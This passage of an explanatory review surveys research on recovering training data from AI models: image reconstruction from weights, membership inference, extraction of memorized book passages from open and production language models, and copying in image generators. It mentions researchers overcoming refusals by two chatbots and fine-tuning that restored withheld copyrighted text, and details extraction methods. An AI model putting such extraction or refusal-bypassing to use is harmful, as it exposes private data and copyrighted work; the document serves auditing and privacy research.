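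An attacker can detect some of these substitutes from the network's outputs. Points on the margin should all have outputs of the same size, but the outputs at 1 and 3 are 1 and 3. However, Refael and colleagues prove that for two-layer networks, some substitutes pass this check. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. According to the equation, each first-layer unit's weights are a weighted sum of the training images, so the weights attached to that pixel are zero. Each image can then be split into two copies, one with the pixel at 1,000 and the other with it at −1,000, without changing the activation pattern or the output. Larger pixel values work too, so the substitutes can be arbitrarily far from the real data. The argument works whenever the training images leave some direction in the space of possible images unused, which always happens when there are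 fewer images than pixel values.

No real image has a pixel value of −1,000, so even a simple prior rules out that dataset. But the prior can still allow splits that keep every pixel in range, or a blend of two similar photographs. If the photographs were medical scans, an outsider could reconstruct a convincing scan of a patient who does not exist.

### Weakening the prior

Refael and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on what the attacker knows. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random points in 784 dimensions, all at distance 1 from the origin, then started the search from points at various other distances. Even the five best reconstructions were further from the training data when the starting distance was further from 1. All the runs ended with almost the same objective value, between 330 and 332, so an attacker could not have used it to tell the good runs from the bad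 ones. But the substitutes in the theorem have an objective value of exactly zero, so some of these runs may have got stuck before reaching any solution.

For CIFAR, the researchers shifted all the pixel values by a constant unknown to the attacker. This required no retraining, because changing the biases in the network's first layer has the same effect. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed completely. Many of the reconstructions looked like averages of several training images, as the merge lemma would suggest. The researchers propose a secret shift as a defense but accept that an attacker might be able to infer the data's range from the model.

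They also conclude that longer training makes recovery harder. This is surprising because the equation holds exactly only in the limit of endless training. They reason that as the error in the equation shrinks, the distance over which a point can safely be split grows, and that this distance grows without limit if the data leave a direction unused. But this is a theorem about which substitutes exist, and their experiments did not compare networks trained for different lengths of time. Haim and colleagues reported that more training improved the reconstructions, although their results after 10,000 and 1 million passes through the data looked very similar. It is therefore unclear whether longer training protects anyone in practice.

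### When the weights do determine the data

In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which the equation has only one solution. They studied two-layer networks whose units raise their input to a fixed power instead of applying ReLU. With the first power, the equation determines only a weighted sum of the training examples, and with the second, only a matrix of their products. With the third power or higher, an auditor can recover the individual examples on the margin exactly if the network is wide enough and the examples are linearly independent and of equal length.

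This does not contradict the split lemma, which assumes that the gradient changes linearly with the input. For a single cubic unit, $\Phi(x)=v(wx)^3$ with $v=w=1$, the gradient is $(x^3,3x^3)$. At 2 it is $(8,24)$, but the average of the gradients at 1 and 3 is $(14,42)$, so the half-and-half split fails.

The width condition is very demanding, although the paper calls it moderate. For cubic units and images with $d$ pixel values, the network needs at least $d(d+1)/2$ units. For MNIST, that is 307,720 units, whereas the networks in the experiments had 1,000 units per hidden layer. The theorem shows that unique recovery is possible in principle, but it doesn't explain why the attack succeeded on those networks.

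*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves a reconstruction guarantee for networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the second layer learns. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability every training example has a reconstruction that is closer to it than any other training example is. The attacker must know the random first layer and the length of the data vectors, and the search must find the best possible solution. The required width is at least proportional to the fourth power of the number of training examples, a factor of 100 million for 100 examples. In practice, reconstruction can work on much narrower networks, but without the guarantee.

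Tansley and colleagues also show that less width is enough if the data occupy only a few dimensions and the search stays within them. In the work of Refael and colleagues, unused dimensions allowed the substitutes to drift away from the real data, but an attacker who knows which dimensions the data occupy can exclude those substitutes. For ordinary two-layer networks, Tansley and colleagues estimate these dimensions from how the first-layer weights changed during training, which requires a copy of the starting weights.

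Recovery is also possible without any access to weights, if the model is a kernel method. Such a model makes predictions by comparing a new input with stored training examples:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity, and $\alpha_i$ is the coefficient of training example $x_i$. In *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) query the model at many points and search for a set of candidate examples that would produce the same outputs. For a wide range of kernels, they prove that any exact solution contains every training example if the number of queries exceeds $n(d+2)$, where $n$ is the number of candidate examples and $d$ is the input dimension. For 500 CIFAR-sized images, that is about 1.5 million queries. They also recovered recognizable celebrity photographs from a model trained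 on 500 images. Hidden weights therefore can't be assumed to protect the training data, but the result concerns models whose formula contains the training examples.

Even if the reconstruction problem has a unique solution, the search may not find it. Shen and colleagues improve the search by splitting: they occasionally replace a candidate image with two slightly different copies, each with half its coefficient, when this lowers the objective. They tested this on networks trained on 100 images, using an attack that also uses the starting weights. They compared 25 of the better reconstructions for each dataset, and splitting improved 21 on CIFAR and 21 on MNIST. Poor reconstructions on CIFAR hardly changed. They also ran the original attack, without splitting, on a network trained on 500 images. The objective kept falling throughout, but the reconstructions first moved closer to the training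 images and then further away. An attacker who waits for the lowest objective value may therefore get worse reconstructions.

### Training-like images

All the neural-network attacks described so far used small training sets, and most used fully connected networks. *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (Suhail and Sethi, 2024) attacks convolutional networks trained on up to 60,000 images, without using the equation. It trains a generator to produce varied images that the classifier labels confidently, even after small changes to the pixels. The images must also have a small loss gradient with respect to the weights, as training examples tend to. A later version, *TLDR* (Suhail, Gupta and Sethi, 2026), reports that its reconstructions score high on a standard measure of structural similarity to the training images for several architectures.

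The reconstructions are best called "training-like" because the attack's objective does not single out images that were in the training set. New images that the classifier handles well also tend to have confident labels and small gradients. In the 2024 experiments, reconstruction quality fell as the training set grew, and some CIFAR reconstructions captured only the general structure of their class. A high similarity score does not show that a training image was recovered either, because MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, and almost any well-formed 7 will look like one of them. A fairer test would also compare each reconstruction with an equally large set of images that the model never saw. If those are just as close, the attack has recovered only the general appearance of a 7, as class inversion does.

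### What holding the training set makes possible

An auditor who holds the training set can tell a successful reconstruction from a blend of several examples. The auditor can also give the search the correct pixel range, stop it when the images are best, and obtain the starting weights if the developer kept them. Each of these advantages lets the auditor recover more examples than an outsider could. To estimate the danger from outsiders, the auditor should run the search with only an outsider's knowledge and use the training set only for scoring. A second run with every advantage shows how much a better-informed attacker might recover.

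Knowing the training examples also makes the calculation much simpler, because their gradients are then known too and only the coefficients in the equation remain unknown. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) uses this for membership inference. The tester has the weights and a pool of candidates that includes at least part of the training set, and solves for one coefficient per candidate. A large coefficient is evidence that the candidate was in the training data. There is at most one solution when the pool has fewer candidates than the network has weights and no candidate's gradient is a combination of the others'. In the single-unit example, a pool containing 1, 2 and 3 fails the second condition because the gradient at 2 is the average of the other two. Pools of real photographs are less likely to contain such exact combinations.

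Golbari and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets, in settings where the tester did not know how the model had been trained. It outperformed existing membership tests when the pool covered most of the training set, and remained competitive when the pool covered only 10%. Training examples far from the boundary should have small coefficients, so a small coefficient does not show that an example was absent. A large coefficient also does not show that an outsider could reconstruct the example. A coefficient can be split among near-duplicates, so an auditor should add their coefficients together before deciding that none of them matters.

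### The distance to deployed models

How well images can be reconstructed depends on the training method as well as the size of the network. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) adapted the equation to two other optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. They attacked networks trained on 500 MNIST or CIFAR images. In the main experiments, networks trained with Muon, a recent optimizer, gave the clearest reconstructions. Plain gradient descent gave coarser ones, and Adam's were mostly unrecognizable. In the theoretical limit for Adam, the equation depends only on which weights are largest in absolute value and on their signs, which gives far too few constraints to identify the images. Adam and its variants are the usual choice for large language models. The researchers do not claim a privacy guarantee, and a different kind of attack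 might still work.

Deployed models also differ in other ways from the models on which these attacks succeeded. Golbari and colleagues describe attacks based on the equation as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple, fully connected networks. Those networks also trained for far longer than usual, and the one trained on 500 CIFAR images could tell animals from vehicles in new photographs only 78% of the time. Large models also have far fewer equations per unknown. The small CIFAR network had more than two weights for every unknown pixel value, while the larger models in the *Hubble* experiments had 8 billion weights and up to 500 billion tokens of training text, or about 60 per weight. The weights of such a model cannot determine its whole training text, but they can still hold particular passages.

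## How much memorized text can be drawn out of a language model?

An auditor cannot reconstruct a large language model's whole training text from its weights, but can test for a particular passage by prompting the model. The standard test takes 100 tokens of a known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces exactly the next 50 (about 37 English words). The model uses greedy decoding, which adds the most likely token at each step, so the same prompt always produces the same continuation. Researchers call a successful test discoverable extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard measure both in research and in developers' reports on new models.

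The test suits base models, which continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots have been further trained to answer users conversationally, and they tend not to complete passages, so they may fail the test even when they have memorized the text.

### One attempt or a thousand

Greedy decoding is also not how most people use a language model. Programs usually draw each token at random according to its probability, often from only the 40 most likely tokens. The same prompt then gives different continuations, and the auditor wants to know how often the memorized one comes out. The probability of a 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the true text up to that point:

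$$p=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_{50}$$

This product shrinks quickly. If every token has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of only about 0.5%. The auditor can find $p$ without generating any text, because running the model once over the true text gives the probability of every token in it. This takes about as much computation as the standard test, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which the companies behind chatbots often withhold.

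Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The standard test does not count one passage as memorized by LLaMA 1 with 13 billion weights, because the model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the book. But the exact text has a probability of 14%, so the model would produce it about once in every seven attempts.

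If $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a passage has a probability of $p=0.001$ of appearing in a single reply, the chance that it appears at least once in $n=1{,}000$ independent attempts is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. About 3,000 attempts would raise it to 95%. Someone can therefore easily obtain a passage that almost never appears in a single reply by asking repeatedly.

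The 2025 book study by Cooper and colleagues counts a passage as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the 50 tokens must have an average probability of about 87% each to reach it. Ordinary prose rarely stays that predictable for 50 tokens.

### Allowing for small differences

A test for exact text misses a copy that differs by one comma. The beam-search paper by Cooper and colleagues therefore counts a continuation as near-verbatim if at most five edits turn it into the true 50 tokens. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The risk for a passage is the combined probability of all such continuations.

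With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing just two tokens in a passage can produce more than a trillion variants, far too many to check one by one. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate for a passage with a risk near 0.1% requires about 100,000 attempts.

Decoding-constrained beam search follows only the most promising variants, keeping 20 partial continuations at a time. At each step it extends each one with its 40 most likely next tokens, giving up to 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the last token it keeps all the candidates, discards those more than five edits from the true text, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some valid variants. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

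The search works because a memorized continuation must use the model's most likely token at almost every step. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, and ten of them would bring the continuation's probability below the 0.1% threshold ($0.5^{10}\approx0.00098$), so it can contain at most nine. For the *Gatsby* passage, the search found near-verbatim continuations with a combined probability of about 72%, roughly five times that of the exact text.

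The researchers compared these measures on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the published training data of the language model OLMo 2 32B. The table gives the share of passages extracted under each measure.

| | Exact text only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test (top left) found fewer than a quarter as many passages as the broadest measure. Allowing edits seems to have added few false hits, since the rates stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training, which it could not have memorized.

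The difference was larger for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, where 1,606 overlapping passages counted as extracted only when the researchers allowed edits. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the model's 40 most likely next tokens. Some of these passages had a near-verbatim probability of over 0.85. The edits are often trivial, such as an extra space after a dash, and wouldn't matter to a novelist claiming copyright infringement, but private data such as phone numbers still require an exact match.

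### Steering the model back to the training text

Sometimes a model predicts most of a passage correctly but gets one or two tokens wrong, after which greedy decoding may diverge from the original text. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, counted these errors. They gave the model the true text up to each point and checked whether its most likely next token was correct. They did this for the last 10 tokens of each of 7,000 training passages from sources such as web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. Pythia-6.9b, an open research model, made no errors on 10.5% of the passages and one or two errors on just under 19%. Code was the easiest to recover, with no errors on more than 40% of the passages.

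Their method, membership decoding, tries to correct the errors during generation by consulting a second, smaller model. At each step it looks at the target model's 20 most likely tokens. If $f$ is the probability that the target gives a token and $h$ is the probability from the smaller model, the token's score is

$$\frac{f}{0.75\,h+0.25}$$

Membership decoding picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the target gives "old" a probability of 50% and the true next word, "Navajo", 30%. Greedy decoding would choose "old". If the smaller reference model gives them 60% and 2%, the scores are about 0.71 for "old" and 1.13 for "Navajo", so membership decoding chooses "Navajo". Any model would give a common word like "old" a high probability, but if the target gives "Navajo" a much higher probability than the reference model does, that suggests it was trained on the passage. A reference model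 with only 70 million weights was enough to guide a target with 12 billion. The method recovered some of the passages in which greedy decoding makes one or two errors.

Chen and Shokri call every passage with at least one error partially memorized, which comes to 89.5% of the total. This overstates memorization, because any good language model gets many tokens right in text it has never seen. Five correct tokens out of 10 are therefore no evidence of memorization, and a model can even get all 10 right by guessing.

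### Guesses, prompts and quotations

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such guesses succeed. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended, then checked the continuations. When they required only 10 matching tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate estimated from the newer articles was 1.84%. Guessing would therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. When they required 50 matching tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one newer passage counted in the second figure contained text from before the cutoff.

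An auditor can use such unseen texts, called controls, to decide how high a score has to be before it counts as evidence. The controls should resemble the suspected text in source, format and length, and the auditor has to test both in exactly the same way. If there are $N$ controls, the auditor calculates for each suspected passage

$$\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

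If none of 999 controls scores as high as the passage, the result is 0.1%, meaning that a comparable passage the model had never seen would score that high at most once in a thousand times. The researchers applied this 0.1% standard to the Wikipedia passages, scoring each by the probability of its true continuation. After subtracting the expected false positives, they found memorization in 2.64% of the passages with 50-token continuations and 1.06% with 10-token continuations, even though the 10-token test had produced far more matches.

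Controls also show when the prompt has supplied the answer. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence can do so equally well whether the sentence was in its training data or written that morning. The problem is harder to notice in one published method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence and treats success as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 13B to output the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. They then did the same with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

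A control text may quote older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent novel that the researchers used as a control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. The researchers removed such quotations before setting the threshold.

A book passage recovered from a model may have reached the training data through a review or a fan site instead of the book. Recovering it shows that the model memorized the passage, but doesn't prove that the developer trained on a copy of the book. To make that claim, an auditor has to search the web for the recovered text and give the most weight to long passages that don't appear on any website.

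### Whole books from open models

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. A novelist can learn little about one book from such an average, so the 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues tested 200 individual books on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training.

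Researchers slid a 100-token window through each book, 10 characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, which gives roughly 27,000 windows. The windows overlap heavily because outsiders don't know how a developer divided a book into training sequences, and the model may reproduce a passage from one starting point but not from another a few words away.

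Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, at least by this measure. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. From the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book without any randomness.

Differences between models are just as large. In the beam-search study, the number of extractable windows in *The Great Gatsby*, including near-verbatim ones, rose from 240 for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to 535 for the 13-billion model and 4,324 for the 70-billion model. A result for one model in a family therefore can't be assumed to hold for the others.

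*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports how much of four books Llama 3.1 70B memorized, using a newer book by the same author as the control for each. A window of text counted as memorized if the model assigned it a higher probability than it assigned any window in the control. The memorized share was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one window passed for the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

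The highest score in one control book is a fairly rough threshold, since a different control might have scored higher. But the results don't depend much on the exact threshold. When Cooper and colleagues required a probability 100,000 times as high, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed.

The thresholds are very low, between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. A probability of $10^{-21}$ can be good evidence of memorization if comparable unseen text never has a probability close to that. But someone would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The researchers therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that pass the threshold and that the model would almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per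 passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable verbatim, or 18.7% with up to five edits.

An auditor should report both kinds of figure, since the 68.5% concerns what is in the weights and the 12.3% concerns what a determined user could extract with this method.

### Books from production models

Companies usually provide their chatbots through interfaces that return only text, and they add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted work. Researchers recovered training text from OpenAI's GPT-2 in work published in 2021, and from an early ChatGPT in 2023. The longest exact passage they recovered from ChatGPT was slightly over 4,000 characters.

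*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract whole books from Grok 3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in August and September 2025. The researchers notified the companies before publishing. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. In the main experiments, all the text after that opening came from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, while the researchers had to overcome refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

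The result of such a test is a very long text that follows the book for a while, departs from it, and perhaps returns. To measure how much of the book it contains, the researchers use near-verbatim recall, which they calculate as follows:

1. Find runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and appear in the same order in both.
2. Join neighboring runs if the gap between them is at most two words and about equally long in both texts. Discard anything shorter than 20 words.
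3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to 10 words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the number of words in the book.

Suppose a story has 1,000 words, and the output contains a run of 60 words from it, then one wrong word, then another run of 45. The two runs join to make 105 matching words. An isolated run of 70 words elsewhere doesn't count, so the recall is 10.5%. The measure misses some copying, including passages that come out in the wrong order, but a match of 100 words is very hard to explain as a guess.

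The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost includes the requests to continue but not the work of overcoming refusals.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

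These results are atypical. The researchers tried 11 books still under copyright, and most runs gave a recall of 10% or less. They had picked most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, so a random selection would probably have given even less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, and two that are out of copyright, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. None of the four models could continue past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012.

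A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 is about 3,700. A percentage may also be low because the model refused to continue, not because it had memorized little. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but a more intensive search recovered more text from the model by supplying it with more of the books.

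Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models in the table. They adjusted the settings separately for each model to get as much text as possible, and mostly reported the single best run. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings greatly changed the recall for the same book. The researchers also had to overcome refusals from only two of the models, so the effort was unequal. A fair comparison would need many more runs under the same conditions. The table shows that each model had memorized at least the text that came out, but not which had memorized the most.

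As a control, the researchers used a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. Every model failed to continue the novel's opening. This is reassuring, but the control therefore never reached the stage at which they measure recall, so it provides no error rate for the percentages. The evidence for the percentages is the length of the matching passages. All four models are now more than a year old, and the figures can't be applied to their successors, which may have different training data and safeguards.

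### How much fine-tuning brings back

A refusal can also hide memorized text that becomes available again when the model is later changed. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning three production models made them output passages from copyrighted books that they had previously withheld.

The paper reports that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but this figure is disputed. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the longest passages, of hundreds of words, are genuine, but argues that the method behind the figure is invalid. The method counts every run of five or more words that matches the book, and pools the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The usual minimum is about 37 words.

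The prompts also contained summaries of the excerpts. The researchers discarded any five-word phrase that appeared in both the prompt and the output, but Cooper points out that a model can still build a match from words scattered through the prompt. In an invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to "go down to the marsh". The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to be in the book, and all eight words count as memorized.

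Liu and colleagues report a control for guessing. They compared books with outputs that the models had written about unrelated books, and found an average match of 11.1%. The averages in the main experiments were 35% for books by the author whose work was used in fine-tuning and 49% for books by other authors, so common phrases can't explain most of the result. But the prompts in this control summarized the wrong book, so it can't show how many matches in the main experiments came from the summaries. To measure that, the researchers would have to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

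The paper's breakdown of matches by length gives a better idea of how much of the matching text is strong evidence of memorization. In the experiments on other authors, 76.6% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, so less than 3% of the average book came out in long runs. In one striking exception, long runs from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Neither guessing nor a summary could plausibly account for that, although the runs came from many separate outputs and someone would need the book to put them in order.

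The researchers also investigated whether the models had learned the text from the books themselves or from quotations on the web. They searched for the 50 longest passages recovered from each book in two collections of web text totaling over 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match. They regard this as evidence that the developers trained on complete copies, and note that 80 of the 81 books are in well-known pirated collections. But when they ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% of those long passages had no match. Most of the long passages were therefore on the web in some form, where a model could have learned them.

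## How do image generators compare, and can success rates be compared at all?

Image generators rarely reproduce a training image exactly, so researchers have to decide how close a picture must be to count as a copy. The number of copies they find depends heavily on that decision. Text is easier to compare because researchers can count the edits that separate a passage from the original book.

### Many pictures from one caption

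Much of the research concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to a training image and adjusts the model to predict that noise better. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the model to remove a little at a time, guided by a caption. Different starting noise normally leads to a different image.

If a caption keeps producing the same picture whatever the starting noise, the model has probably memorized it. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used this to attack Stable Diffusion v1.4, which had trained on 160 million captioned images:

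1. They picked the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, or 175 million in total.
2. For each caption, they looked for a group of at least 10 pictures that were all nearly identical to one another. Some pictures seemed alike only because they shared a gray background, so the researchers cut each picture into 16 tiles and compared the tiles that differed most.
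3. They compared the pictures from these groups with the training images.

For the last step, they measured the distance between two images $a$ and $b$ with $d$ pixel values each:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

The distance between two images is 0 if they are identical and 1 if one is all black and the other all white. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02, and the copy of the Ann Graham Lotz photograph was 0.031 from the original. The researchers counted 94 extracted images with a distance limit of 0.15, and 109 when they judged by eye. The attack needs only black-box access, but the attacker must know captions from the training set.

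Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. This overstates the role of duplication, because the researchers searched only for heavily duplicated images. But when they tried the 10,000 most unusual training images instead, they recovered none. They also removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained a smaller diffusion model. The number of training images they could extract fell from 1,280 to 986, so duplication was only part of the cause.

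Researchers recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated training images from Imagen, a larger Google model. This 2.3% success rate is not directly comparable with the 0.03% for Stable Diffusion, because the Stable Diffusion search went much further down the list, to images with fewer duplicates. The researchers also recovered 3 of the 500 unusual images they tried on Imagen, which is better evidence that it memorized more.

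### Searches without the training captions

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) presents an attack that needs much less computation than earlier ones. It also describes partial copies called template verbatims, in which the model reproduces most of a training image but changes one part, such as the pattern on a rug. Webster also extracted images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4.

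Online shops are a likely source of such templates, because they place thousands of designs on the same product photograph. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, used this to attack Stable Diffusion v1.4 without access to its training data. They took 108 product phrases from shop websites, added words such as "Galaxy" or "blue", and generated 11,400 pictures. They found 67 templates and traced many to photographs on the web. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. They also found weaker traces of the same templates in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1.

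Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, report that exact copies of training images mostly disappeared in Stable Diffusion v2.1. They attribute this to a change in how the program pads short captions, although the new version also has a different text encoder. They add that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux for memorization.

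An auditor can also search without captions. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) start from an arbitrary picture, add a large but incomplete amount of noise, remove it with the model, and repeat up to 10,000 times. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, the picture sometimes settled on one image, such as a room with a yellow chair, for over 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search found near-duplicates of the room on shop websites. The method requires control over the noise but doesn't require reading the weights. The researchers give no total count of recovered images, so we can't calculate a success rate from their results.

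### Giving the model part of the image

Autoregressive image generators predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) attacked several of these generators trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each model, they selected the five training images per category whose pieces it predicted best, for 5,000 candidates in total. They then gave the model the beginning of each candidate and had it generate the rest.

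The attack recovered 698 images from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H. It recovered none from smaller versions of these models. To check for false hits, the researchers also ran the attack on images that the models had not trained on, and it recovered none of them.

The paper compares the 698 images from 5,000 attempts with the 50 that Nasr and colleagues identified without a false positive among 175 million pictures. The comparison is unfair because the autoregressive models received part of the target image, whereas Stable Diffusion received only a caption. Kowalczuk and colleagues also used the training images to select the most promising candidates.

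### How the threshold sets the count

Kowalczuk and colleagues counted a picture as a copy if its SSCD score was at least 0.75. SSCD is a neural network trained to detect copied images. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar two lists are, with a maximum of 1. SSCD can recognize a cropped or recolored copy, which a pixel comparison would miss.

Researchers disagree about the threshold. Kim and No use 0.5, while *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) counts a prompt as memorized if at least one of 20 pictures scores above 0.7. A prompt whose best picture scores 0.6 would count as memorized only in Kim and No's study. As with text, the number of attempts also affects the success rate.

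A suitable threshold also depends on the subject, because real photographs of the same kind of thing already resemble each other. *ScoreDial* (2026) compared each photograph in several training sets with its nearest neighbor in the same set. The average score was 0.28 for interiors, 0.56 for soap and 0.66 for food. At a threshold of 0.5, a typical food photograph would count as a copy of another one. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.85 because all pictures of embryos look alike.

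Even a very high score can be misleading. In an example from *MONET* (2026), two bar charts made from the same template scored 0.92 although their data were completely different. That pair should count in a search for copied layouts but not in one for leaked data.

Pixel distance has similar problems. When Nasr and colleagues applied a strict limit of 0.05 to small CIFAR-10 pictures, nearly all the apparent copies were blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore checked whether each generated image was unusually closer to its nearest training image than to the next nearest ones. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image but about equally close to many others. A genuine copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost everything else.

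A picture of a famous subject can also be mistaken for a copy of a training photograph. Stable Diffusion, for example, can produce a recognizable picture of Barack Obama that is not close to any particular photograph it was trained on. Sharma and Martiniani tested for this difference by removing the prompt and continuing to add and remove noise. The Lotz photograph persisted for 1,000 further cycles in four of five runs, whereas a picture in the style of the *Abbey Road* album cover dissolved within a few cycles. Overall resemblance scores don't reliably separate the two cases. In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025), pictures with the highest possible resemblance score ranged from 0.04 to 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1, in how much visual material they shared with the original.

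Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show how much the success rate for a single model depends on the rule for counting copies. They examined 61 images that earlier work had identified as memorized by Stable Diffusion v1.4. A pixel comparison found copies of only 5. The common rule found 39, because it counts an image as copied if even one generated picture has an SSCD score above 0.5.

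They also replaced the fixed threshold with controls, as in the tests on text. For each of the 61 images, they took the median score of the pictures generated from its captions. They compared it with the medians for 300 training images that the model had not memorized, each scored against pictures generated from its own caption. This identified 36 images, with at most 5% of them expected to be false hits. Using the highest score instead of the median for both groups identified about 46. The median detects images that the model usually copies, and the highest score also detects those it copies occasionally.

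As with text, the result depends on scoring the controls and the suspected images in the same way. Majhi and Bagchi also tried ranking an image against random images by how closely each resembled the pictures generated from the first image's caption. This method gave 596 false hits among 2,365 images that the model had not memorized. A caption such as "red mug on a wooden table" leads to pictures that look more like the photograph it describes than like a random one.

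Templates need another matching rule. For Stable Diffusion 2, the researchers found no copies when they compared generated pictures only with the image paired with the caption, but 189 of 197 prompts produced a match when they accepted any candidate image that shared the template.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked
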